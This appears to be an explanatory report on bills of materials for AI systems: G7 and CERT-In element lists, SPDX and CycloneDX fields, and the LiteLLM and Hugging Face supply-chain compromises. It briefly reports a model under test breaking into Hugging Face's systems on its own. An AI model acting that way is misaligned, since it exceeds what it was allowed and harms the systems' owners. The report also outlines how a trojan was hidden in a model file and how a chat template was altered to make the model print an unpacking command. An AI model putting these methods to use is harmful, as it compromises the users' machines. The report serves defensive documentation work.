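# Verifying AI models and documenting their components: common methods and transparency requirements

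## What an AI system is made of, and what there is to verify

Companies that sell AI products rarely make every part themselves. They take a model from one developer, code from dozens of open-source projects and data from other sources, and they often rent the computers. A hospital, bank or ministry that buys the product often cannot tell what it contains or whether the seller's claims about its safety are true. Documenting the components of AI systems, and verifying both the documents and the way the systems behave, are meant to address this problem. Some governments now require parts of this work, and security agencies and standards bodies are trying to agree on common methods.

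### The parts and who supplies them

An AI model is a trained program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, called weights or parameters. To train a language model, a developer starts with random weights, runs text through the program, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times and stores the resulting weights in a set of large files. The code that uses the weights to generate text is short by comparison, and many models share nearly the same code. An AI system is one or more models together with the software, data and services that make them usable.

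A hypothetical vendor sells hospitals an assistant for drafting letters. Training a model from scratch would have cost far too much, so the vendor started from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model has 8 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 16 GB, stored in four files. The vendor then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a small, specialised collection of 40,000 letters. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the code. The vendor also added a document database, which the assistant searches for material to use in a letter, and an open-source serving library, which loads the weights, receives requests and returns the drafts.

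Most AI systems have more or less the same anatomy, though the suppliers vary.

| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its weights | Produces the text, image or decision | A large AI developer or research group |
| Training data | Shapes the base model's weights | The base model's developer, who gathers it from the web, licences and other datasets |
| Fine-tuning data | Adapts the weights to one job | The company selling the product, or its customers |
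| Code libraries | Do the arithmetic, networking and file handling | Open-source volunteers and companies, through public registries |
| Serving software | Runs the model and answers requests | An open-source project or a cloud company |
| Hardware | Trains and runs the model | Chip makers, often by way of a cloud company |
| Outside services | Provide a hosted model, a search engine or a database over the network | Other companies, which can change them without notice |
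| Agents and tools | Let the model act, for example by querying a database or sending an email | The product's seller, open-source projects, tool makers |

These parts, and knowledge of them, are scattered across organisations. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that the owner of the data, the trainer of the model and the operator of the finished system are often different organisations, which makes it hard to enforce any standard across all of them. The vendor in the example can read its 40,000 letters, but it knows only what the publisher chose to disclose about the text used to train the base model. The hospital knows only what the vendor passes on.

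### A compromised release in October 2026

Attackers have taken a strong interest in software like the hospital assistant's serving library, though it probably looks like the dullest part of the system. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that companies' applications use to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through a single interface, so it holds the keys to all of those accounts. On 21 October 2026, version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install packages. It contained malware that stole passwords and keys.

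*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file containing the master key to one of the project's internal tools, which the project accidentally published in May. Staff noticed and took the file down but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get a token belonging to the owner of the project's account on GitHub, which hosts the source code. With that token and two more stolen from engineers, the attacker pointed the project's release pipeline at a different repository, requested a release under one identity and approved it under another. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the attacker's repository differed from the real one by a single hyphen in the owner's name. According to LiteLLM, the genuine pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious package,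 so its signature and origin both looked correct.

The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The number of downloads doesn't show how many users were harmed, and by 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

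This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March an attacker bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Later estimates of the damage also differ widely. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, connects the attack to a data breach at the recruiting startup Mercor, after which Meta stopped working with the firm.

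After the March attack, the project adopted a PyPI scheme that lets users see whether a release came through the project's usual workflow. The scheme would have exposed a repeat of that attack, but it didn't help in October because the October release came through the usual workflow.

If the hospital vendor had rebuilt its assistant during those two hours, with a gateway like this one set to install the newest version, an attacker would probably have obtained the password to the document database. The 16 GB of weights would have been unchanged, and the letters would have read as well as before. PyPI estimates from the March figures that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were set to install the newest version.

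### The software bill of materials

After an attack like that, everyone who runs software has to find out quickly whether they use the affected component, and where. The software bill of materials (SBOM) exists largely for this purpose. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other, typically with versions and licences.

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the bill of materials back to itemised drawings for weapons factories in the First World War. The software industry adopted the idea much later, at first mostly to keep track of licences. In July 2018 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) formalised the software bill of materials (SBOM) as a tool for mapping software dependencies. Executive Order 14028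 of May 2021 then required SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies, and two months later NTIA published the minimum elements that an SBOM should contain.

That December, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging library that was used, often unnoticed, in more than 10 million software projects. Organisations with a good list of their software components could search it for the library. Others had to check their systems one by one and ask their suppliers to do the same.

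The most concrete benefit of an SBOM is a faster response in an emergency, though SBOM advocates hope for more. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) also argues that if buyers can see where components come from, sellers have a reason to stop using badly sourced ones. That seems plausible, but it depends on buyers reading the lists and acting on them.

A list of code packages omits major parts of an AI system, including the model's weights and training data. The package list for the hospital assistant can be identical before and after the vendor fine-tunes the model, even though the assistant now writes quite different letters. The same would be true if someone replaced the four weight files with those of another model of the same design. If the 40,000 letters contain an outdated dosing habit, the model can learn it and repeat it in new letters without any version number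 changing. Finding the cause would require knowing which letters were used for fine-tuning, which the SBOM doesn't record.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency argued in 2023 that AI is software, so models and the data behind them belong in ordinary SBOMs. Safronov and colleagues think existing SBOMs fall short, partly because owners keep retraining their AI systems, which soon makes a static inventory out of date. In practice, the AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, combines the two positions by extending a full SBOM to cover models, datasets and other AI components. Friedman and Leiserson insist that the SBOM be full, including the software that connects agents to their tools. The LiteLLM attacks support this, since a record of models and datasets alone would have missed the component that did the damage. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies call their version an "SBOM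 for AI". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the concept, and the agencies followed it with a list of minimum elements in 2026.

### Three questions that people run together

A hospital that asks its AI vendor "Have you verified this?" may be asking what the system contains, whether the record of its contents is accurate, or whether the model is safe. A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the other two, as recent incidents show.

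A bill of materials compiled from model names can be complete and neatly formatted but still wrong. On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, published files under the name "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Anyone relying on the name would have listed them as a small, fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog inspected the files and found a program for stealing credentials, and no model weights. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

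Even an accurate record of a system's components does not show that the system is secure. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own, as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported. As the model's developer, OpenAI was presumably in the best position to write an accurate bill of materials for it, but even a perfectly accurate one would not have predicted the break-in. Safronov and colleagues similarly warn that "trusted", as they use the word in their scheme for signing AI components, does not mean secure. The same limit applies to ordinary code, as when the October release of LiteLLM put a genuine signature on a malicious package.

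A model can also behave normally while its files hide malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. That is a tiny share, though one scan may not detect every malicious repository. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, at the end of the model file, after the weights. The attacker later altered the chat template, a piece of text in the same file that the software applies to every prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. Before that change, a tester could have asked the model thousands of questions and found nothing odd, because the extra bytes play no part in computing the answers. A list of code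 packages would not have revealed the trojan either.

### Three meanings of "verification"

The word "verification" causes similar trouble, because specialists in different fields use it for different jobs.

For a software security engineer, verification usually means checking a record. The hospital vendor computes a hash for each of the four weight files, a short value that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. The hospital recomputes the hashes on the files it receives and compares them with the vendor's. The check takes minutes and gives a yes-or-no result. A match shows that the hospital has the files the vendor meant to send, but not whether they are any good.

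People who evaluate models use "verification" to mean testing, in which they give the model a set of tasks and see what it does. Testing cannot fully rule out errors. Suppose a doctor reads 500 letters drafted by an AI assistant and finds no dangerous error. If those letters are a fair sample of the assistant's work, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% level of confidence. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a week could be sending up to six dangerous ones. The result holds only for the kinds of letter in the sample and the version of the model that the doctor tested.

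In arms control, and increasingly in AI policy, verification means checking that a company or a state keeps a commitment. An AI developer may have promised to test each new model before release, and two governments might one day agree to limit the size of training runs. The hospital's vendor may have promised never to train its next model on the hospital's letters. The hospital could not learn for certain from its four weight files whether the vendor is keeping that promise, because the evidence is in the vendor's training logs, contracts and computers, and the vendor decides who gets to see them. Checking such a promise requires access to that evidence and repeated visits, since the vendor could keep the promise at first and break it later.

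## Deciding what a bill of materials for AI must record

A hospital can find in its vendor's record only the facts that the vendor wrote down, so someone must first decide which facts to include. The broadest official list is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on 12 May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it with the European Commission. It lists 50 pieces of information, called elements, in seven clusters.

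The list is voluntary, and its AI elements add to those that any program's SBOM should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated those general elements in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM document, and eight describe each component, for example by name, version, producer and licence. The hospital vendor would fill in those eight for every code library in its assistant, and use the G7 elements for the model and the letters.

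### The seven clusters

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | SBOM author, SBOM version, data format name, data format version, author signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship |
| System level properties (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input/output properties, intended application area |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input-output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
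| Dataset properties (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware |
| Security properties (4) | Security controls, security compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational performance |

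The metadata cluster describes the record itself, and all ten of its elements have a counterpart in CISA's ordinary list. A buyer should probably read the author and the generation context first. The author is whoever ran the tool that produced the record, who may not be the company that made the product. The generation context is the stage at which they ran it, such as before or after the software was built. An outsider who scans the finished assistant can list its libraries but can't tell which letters the vendor used for fine-tuning.

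Under system properties, the vendor lists the assistant's parts, including any outside services it calls, and describes how data moves between them. The data usage element covers logging and whether the vendor uses customers' data to improve the model. If the vendor has promised not to train on the hospital's letters, it can include the promise here, which at least records it in a dated document.

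The infrastructure cluster overlaps with system properties. The working group puts "all software dependencies and frameworks" under system properties, then lists frameworks and third-party libraries again under infrastructure if they are needed to deliver and run the system. Two careful vendors could file the same serving library in different places, so anyone searching for a compromised package has to look in both. For hardware, the agencies ask only for a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists.

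The security cluster covers protective measures (encryption, access controls, defences against malicious prompts), certifications, and links to the producer's security contact file and to a database of known vulnerabilities.

The performance cluster has only two elements, which cover resistance to attack and operational figures such as uptime, speed and the time taken to resolve incidents. The hospital's vendor could fill in both by reporting that the assistant withstands most malicious prompts and is available 99.9% of the time, without mentioning how often its drafts contain the wrong dose. The list comes closest to covering such errors in the model description, where the agencies suggest recording known weaknesses and limitations.

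### Good entries and useless ones

The agencies want the model identifier to include at least one code that a machine can look up, and all such codes if there are several. One common type is the package URL, a standard string that names the site, the component and its version. For a model on a sharing site, the version can be the code of one exact revision, so the entry points to a single set of files. "Llama fine-tune, latest" is useless as an identifier because the files that "latest" refers to will change over time. A name alone can also mislead, as it would have with the fake Llama model that someone uploaded to Hugging Face in November.

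The agencies don't explain how to hash a model stored in several files. They took the phrase "executable component artifact" from the ordinary SBOM and added that for a model this could be the weights, the model file or other related files. The hospital's vendor should list a separate hash for each of its four weight files and name the algorithm. It should do the same for the small files that control how the model reads prompts, since attackers have tampered with those too. If the vendor gives only a single unlabelled hash, the hospital can't check it, because it doesn't know which files to hash or which algorithm to use.

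The dataset cluster has an element for a hash but none for the hash algorithm, which looks like an oversight. CISA calls naming the algorithm "critical for making component hashes useful". The cluster also has no element for a version or date, although a vendor can include both in the description.

A model's lineage is the set of models it descends from, and it matters because a fine-tuned model can inherit faults from its base. If the maker of a base model discovers that somebody poisoned its training data, every company that fine-tuned that model needs to find out. A good entry includes the base model's exact revision, who changed it and how. An entry like "based on a leading open-source model" wouldn't let a hospital check whether its model is affected. The agencies made lineage part of the model description, next to intended uses, weaknesses and software packages, so a vendor may well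 put it in a paragraph that a program can't easily search.

It fits better under the dependency relationship in the metadata cluster. The G7 agencies' definition of this relationship includes a component that is "largely derived from" another, while CISA's July definition covers only a component that another one needs to operate. The hospital's fine-tuned model can run without the original base model's files, so a vendor that followed only CISA's definition could reasonably leave the base model out. A useful entry records that the assistant includes the letter model and that the letter model derives from a particular revision of the base model, neither of which a flat list of the same names would show.

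The two lists also differ on who counts as a component's producer. CISA wants one organisation per component, while the G7 agencies allow several for a model because one company may do the initial training and another the fine-tuning.

Under training properties, the vendor describes how it and others trained the model. A good entry lists the training stages in order, with the company that carried out each one and the data used. The agencies accept a link to documentation instead, but their wording doesn't require the documentation to contain those facts, so a link to a promotional page would also qualify.

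Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and how any synthetic data was generated. "Publicly available data" is a common but poor answer because it could describe an encyclopedia or a dump of stolen medical records. Dates are especially useful. If the recommended dose of a drug changed in 2022, a vendor that knows the dates of the doctors' letters in its dataset can start by checking the older ones.

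For dataset sensitivity, the agencies suggest stating whether the data is personal, freely accessible, copyrighted, sensitive (as medical and financial records are), or related to national security. These categories overlap, so a vendor that picks a single label will usually leave something out. A patient's blog post, for example, can be personal, medical, copyrighted and free to read. The label "confidential" is worse, because it describes how the vendor treats the file rather than its contents.

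Datasets have their own dependency relationship, which covers the software used to create or maintain them and any datasets they derive from. For the hospital's vendor, the most important item would be the program that removed patients' names. If that program turns out to miss hyphenated surnames, the vendor will want to know which datasets it processed, and an entry reading "standard tools" wouldn't show that.

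### Ten entries for the hospital assistant

The table below shows how the vendor might fill in ten of the elements. All the details are invented, including the name Base-8B for the open-weight model the vendor started from.

| Element | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| System components | Letter model 2.3; document database; serving library (see the ordinary SBOM for its version and dependencies) |
| System data usage | The hospital keeps prompts and drafts on its own servers for 30 days. The vendor doesn't receive them or train on them. |
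| Model identifier | Vendor's code LM-2.3, revision 71c0 |
| Model hash value and algorithm | SHA-256; separate values for the four weight files and three configuration files, each next to its file name |
| Model description: lineage | The vendor fine-tuned Base-8B, revision 4e1a, in September 2026 and changed all of its weights. |
| Model training properties | Vendor: supervised fine-tuning, two passes over the letters. Base-8B: see the maker's model card, copy of 2 September 2026 attached. |
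| Dataset provenance: fine-tuning letters | 40,000 letters that doctors at three hospitals wrote between 2019 and 2025. The hospitals supplied them under contract; software removed names and addresses, and staff checked 400 letters by hand. |
| Dataset sensitivity: fine-tuning letters | Medical records. Some identifying details may remain. |
| Dataset provenance: Base-8B's training data | Unknown to the vendor. The maker has not published it. The vendor asked on 4 September 2026 and received no reply. |
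| Dataset sensitivity: Base-8B's training data | Unknown to the vendor, for the same reason. The data may include personal information. |

The hospital can use most of this. It can recompute the hashes, search for news about revision 4e1a, and ask why the staff checked only 1% of the letters. But neither the hospital nor even a diligent vendor can find out whether the base model was trained on other people's medical records.

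### What "unknown" and a link are worth

The G7 agencies explicitly allow "unknown" in a few places, including the versions of the system and the model, and the model's hash if the author of the record has no access to the file. The hash exception is broad because it covers companies that build products on hosted models. These companies send requests over the network and never see the weights, so their records can't tie a product to a particular set of weights. The provider could replace the weights while keeping the model's name, and the record would look the same.

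CISA and its partners set stricter rules for missing information. An SBOM's author has to state whether it doesn't know a missing fact or is withholding it, and should give buyers a way to ask about security-related information it has removed. Buyers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component. These rules apply to all software, including AI systems.

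This is an improvement on an empty field, but the distinction covers only what the author knows or withholds. The maker of Base-8B presumably knows where it got its training data, but the vendor doesn't, so "unknown" is the honest entry even though a company further up the chain has chosen to keep the information to itself. The vendor's note that it asked and got no reply makes this visible in one sentence, and buyers could reasonably insist on such notes.

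The agencies accept links for data usage, training properties and licences, among other things, but the page behind a link can change or disappear after the vendor signs the record, since the signature covers only the address. Attaching a dated copy, as the vendor did with the model card, mostly solves this. For known vulnerabilities, a link is better than a copy because people keep finding new vulnerabilities after the vendor has issued the record.

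In practice, the entries that need human judgement are often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 AIBOMs generated from models on Hugging Face. The files were structurally valid and usually had the basic facts about the component, but intended uses, technical limitations and safety-risk assessments were often missing or thin. A plausible reason is that a program can copy a model's name from a web page, but a person has to identify the model's limitations and write them down. The study used the fields of one common format, not the G7 list. It measured whether those fields were present, so it doesn't show how often the entries were true or helpful.

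Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, welcomed the G7 document but objected to its title. He told CyberScoop for *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'* that elements nobody has to provide are potential elements rather than minimum ones. He has a point, and the agencies haven't been consistent about it. They write that the elements create no requirements, yet *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which the French agency ANSSI posted the next day, calls them "minimum requirements".

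Friedman's other criticism may be harder to fix. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many of the clusters are hard to measure, or even to define in a way that works across organisations. "Robustness", for instance, could refer to any of dozens of tests, and comparing two vendors' scores is of little use unless both used the same test.

People who build AIBOM tools were more positive. Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats told CyberScoop that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, though he thought it dealt poorly with what a system does once it is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both have built AIBOM generators, so they have an interest in AIBOMs being widely adopted.

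Contracts can make a voluntary list binding. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), expects the list to influence procurement rules, security questionnaires and insurers' forms. A hospital can already write the elements it wants into its purchase contract and specify where it won't accept "unknown". It could reasonably require the hashes, the lineage and the provenance of the fine-tuning letters, since the vendor has all of those facts. Requiring the provenance of the base model's training data would be harder, because the vendor might have to switch to a base model whose maker publishes it. That may be worth the trouble for only some buyers.

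### What changed from the 2025 vision

The list grew out of the vision that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on 12 June 2025, a concept paper whose clusters were meant as illustrations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* calls it a "Food for Thought" paper. In the 2026 document, the agencies say they adjusted, added and removed clusters, but they don't say which.

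*Minimum Elements*, a developer's notes for the SBOM-scoring program sbomqs, lists ten headings from the earlier paper: models, learnings, datasets, safety and security, system-level characteristics, key performance indicators, licensing, infrastructure, SBOM verifiability and manufacturer. If the notes are accurate, most of the dropped headings remain as elements. "Learnings", which covered training, moved into the models cluster. Licensing is now split between models and datasets, the manufacturer became the producer, and verifiability became hashes and the author's signature. The metadata cluster seems to be new.

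The more substantial change was from "safety and security" to "security properties", which the agencies limit to cybersecurity measures. They kept a place for filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but a vendor that has tested whether its assistant gives dangerous medical advice has no obvious element for reporting the result.

The agencies also considered an element for a system's autonomy, or how far it makes decisions by itself. They thought it would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, particularly as AI agents develop. They did not make it a separate element because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety requirements.

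The reason for the omission is understandable, since seven governments and the European Commission had to accept the document, but the omission matters. Suppose the hospital's vendor offers two versions of its assistant, one that needs a doctor's approval for every letter and one that sends routine letters by itself. Both use the same model, letters, libraries and email service, and their data flows could look nearly identical in the record. An attacker who took over the second version could send false instructions to patients before anyone noticed. Morgan Lewis advises companies to watch this point as more of them adopt agents. Until the agencies add such an element, a buyer can ask the vendor to mark, under system data flow, each step that needs a person's approval.

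### How India's list differs

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published its own list ten months before the G7 agencies did. Its *Technical Guidelines* (2025) sets out 19 elements for an AIBOM. Many are familiar, such as the model's name, version, developer, licence, data sources, inputs, outputs and intended use. The rest differ from the G7 list mainly in what a buyer could do with them.

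CERT-In asks for performance metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, which are missing from the G7's performance cluster. It also has an element for uses that the developer advises against, where the hospital's vendor could write "not for prescriptions or discharge decisions". Other elements cover the model's environmental impact and the processors, storage and memory it needs. CERT-In asks for known vulnerabilities and their severity ratings in the record itself, whereas the G7 agencies ask for a link. Listing vulnerabilities in the record is convenient at delivery, but the list is out of date as soon as someone finds another flaw.

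CERT-In has no separate element for a hash or for the sensitivity of a dataset. It asks for a digital signature on the model or the AIBOM, and recommends tracking a model's lineage but does not make it an element. It does ask for dataset versions, which the G7 list leaves out. A doctor deciding whether to use the assistant for a particular task would probably learn more from the CERT-In record, while a security team that needs to establish exactly which model the hospital is running would do better with the G7 one. A vendor that sells in both markets could start from the G7 list and add accuracy figures, discouraged uses, environmental impact, dataset versions and hardware needs.

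The two documents also differ in tone. CERT-In writes that all AI supplied to government, public-sector and essential-services organisations "must be accompanied by AIBOM", and that records for government and public-sector buyers must include the listed elements. But these sentences appear under the heading "Recommendations". In *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), the Indian law firm AZB & Partners reads the guidelines as voluntary, though a sign of what the government intends. CERT-In also co-wrote the elements for ordinary SBOMs that CISA published in July 2026, so India and most of the G7 agencies now share a baseline for software but not for AI.

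CERT-In also recommends that organisations buying AI, especially government bodies, build an internal AIBOM from the supplier's and make sure it matches the system's components. For the hospital, that would mean adding whatever its staff have connected to the assistant since delivery, such as a link to the appointments system, which the vendor may not know about.

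## Writing the record in a machine-readable format

In the hours after someone announces that attackers poisoned a base model, a hospital with 300 AI products needs a program that can search every record for one revision or hash. The program works only if all the vendors put the revision in the same place under the same name, and a shared format specifies both. For a hospital with only one AI product, a PDF of the vendor's ten entries would be enough.

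The two dominant formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. According to Zhang and colleagues, SPDX appeared in 2011 to describe software packages and their licences, and CycloneDX followed in 2018 to trace vulnerabilities. Both have since added fields for models and datasets.

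### Which version is the standard

CycloneDX added fields for models and data in version 1.5, in June 2023. The current version is 1.7, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes it a formal standard, ECMA-424.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, introduced an AI profile and a Dataset profile (a profile is a set of fields for one kind of component), and 3.0.1 fixed small errors. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025) lists 3.0 as a formal specification of the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. But the better-known ISO standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, describes version 2.2.1, which has neither profile. ISO (2026) circulated a draft replacement based on 3.0 and by June listed the voting on it as closed. The SPDX project released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026, for testing only. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026)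 lists no final version of 3.1 up to mid-October.

A hospital whose contract asks for "SPDX as standardised in ISO/IEC 5962:2021" could receive a valid record with no AI fields. The contract should specify SPDX 3.0.1 instead.

### The letter model in each format

An SPDX 3 record is a graph, which means a set of things and the statements that link them. The vendor would record its base model, fine-tuned model and 40,000 letters roughly as follows, with most of the required fields left out.

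```
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "ex:base-8b",
  "name": "Base-8B", "software_packageVersion": "4e1a" }

{ "type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "ex:letter-model",
  "name": "Letter model", "software_packageVersion": "2.3" }

{ "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage", "spdxId": "ex:letters",
  "name": "Fine-tuning letters", "dataset_datasetType": ["text"] }

{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "ex:letter-model",
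  "relationshipType": "descendantOf", "to": ["ex:base-8b"] }

{ "type": "Relationship", "from": "ex:letter-model",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn", "to": ["ex:letters"] }
```

SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines 59 kinds of link. None is called "derived from", so the vendor has to use `descendantOf` instead. Each link reads from left to right, as in "the letter model is a descendant of Base-8B". If the vendor swaps the two ends, the record will show Base-8B as a descendant of the letter model, and a program that checks only the format will accept it.

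In CycloneDX, the vendor puts the base model inside the entry for the fine-tuned one.

```
"components": [
  { "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "Letter model", "version": "2.3",
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Base-8B", "version": "4e1a" } ] },
    "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "letters" } ] } } },

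  { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "letters",
    "name": "Fine-tuning letters",
    "data": [ { "type": "dataset",
                "classification": "medical records" } ] }
]
```

This extract follows the pattern of the sample record in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*. The vendor could also describe the letters inside the model's entry, as OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) suggests for private data. The guide also shows how to list each file of a model as its own component and mark the list "complete". This would suit the vendor's four weight files and three configuration files, since each could then have its own hash.

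Neither extract shows whether the vendor fine-tuned Base-8B, compressed it or converted it to another file type. In the guide's example, a model derived from Meta's Llama, the word "fine-tuning" appears only in a free-text description. The example also identifies the original Llama model by name, without a revision, so a buyer who copied that practice couldn't tell which version of the base model it depends on.

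### Where the G7 elements go

The table maps eight items from the G7 list to fields in the two formats.

| G7 element | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | `packageUrl`, `externalIdentifier` | `purl` | Well in both |
| Model hash value and algorithm | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | Well in both |
| Model lineage | `descendantOf` | `pedigree.ancestors` | Well, apart from the kind of change |
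| Model training properties | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` | `approach`, named properties for hyperparameters | Partly; the order of training stages ends up in prose |
| Dataset provenance | `originatedBy`, `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing` | `publisher`, `description` | Better in SPDX |
| Dataset sensitivity | `hasSensitivePersonalInformation`, `confidentialityLevel` | `classification` | Partly; SPDX has no value for medical data |
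| System data usage | No proper field | No proper field | Free text or a custom property |
| Operational performance, such as uptime | No proper field | No proper field | Both formats have metrics, but for the model's quality |

Neither format therefore has a fixed place for the vendor's promise not to train on the hospital's letters. The vendor can put the promise in a description or invent a property for it, but another vendor will probably choose a different property name, so no program could compare the two promises.

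The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group covers autonomy under model properties rather than as a separate element. SPDX has a separate field for it, `autonomyType`, with the values "yes", "no" and "noAssertion". But the ISO draft defines "yes" as fully automated and "no" as having a human involved in any of the decisions. An assistant that needs a doctor's approval for every letter therefore counts as "no", as does one that sends routine letters by itself and refers only the rest to a doctor.

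Neither format is fully machine-readable. Of the 28 fields that SPDX 3.0 created for models and datasets, 15 hold free text, including those for limitations, known biases and how the model was trained. Software can find this text but can't reliably compare it with another vendor's.

All fifteen fields specific to models are optional. A vendor must state a model's name, version, supplier, release date, download address, purpose and licences, all of which would also apply to a code library. The requirements for datasets fit public collections better than private ones, since the vendor has to give a release date and a download address even for 40,000 medical letters that it will never release.

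### How the SPDX fields came about

Several of the people who wrote the SPDX fields describe the process in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025). Their working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week, with anyone free to join. It had held 82 meetings by May 2024. The 92 participants included researchers, developers, product managers and lawyers, though only 20 people attended more than six meetings.

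The group collected 103 candidate fields from its own discussions and from existing schemes such as model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. It kept the fields that served the record's purpose, that could be represented, and that members agreed were necessary. That left 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets, including a few that already existed for ordinary software. The paper gives the total as 36 rather than 38, possibly because some fields appear in both profiles. During a year of public consultation, the group accepted 16 of the 20 changes people submitted.

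The researchers then looked for facts that the fields couldn't hold. The fields covered 13 of the 14 items that the EU AI Act requires when a company registers a high-risk system, all except who took part in the testing. They also covered all 46 requirements the researchers drew from eight studies of compliance, open-source risk and supply chains. Before the release, the researchers had asked ten practitioners outside the group what such a record should contain, without showing them the fields. The fields covered everything the ten named except a system's configuration and deployment, which the group had put off to a later version. A team at a multinational software company found that the fields could supply every answer on its internal ethics and legal checklists.

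This is good evidence that the fields cover what people want to know, but it is little evidence of whether companies will fill them in correctly. Rajbahadur and colleagues did most of the mapping themselves, and a free-text field can hold almost anything. They acknowledge that free text partly explains the close match with medical-device rules.

The main difficulty was deciding what to leave out. Early drafts tried to capture every detail of an AI system, and practitioners objected because most organisations don't keep such details. A full record for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. Even the makers of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image collections in AI research, don't fully disclose their sources. So the group gave up on listing every form of bias and settled for a single field for documented biases. Contributors also left when their employers' priorities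 changed, sometimes with important work unfinished, and the group eventually set up a rotating core team to make decisions.

At a conference, an audience member asked how a program would search the energy-use and performance fields, which then held free text. The question led the group to replace the text with numbers, units and name–value pairs.

The authors acknowledge that the format suits older kinds of AI better than products like the hospital assistant. Systems built on large language models use prompts, agents and safety filters, which version 3.0 has no specific fields for, and the authors say the format needs to change "urgently". They planned to add fields for agents and fine-tuning history in version 3.1. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the first release candidate increases the kinds of link from 59 to 76 and updates both profiles. Use cases for the security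 of AI agents are due in the second.

### Filling the fields automatically

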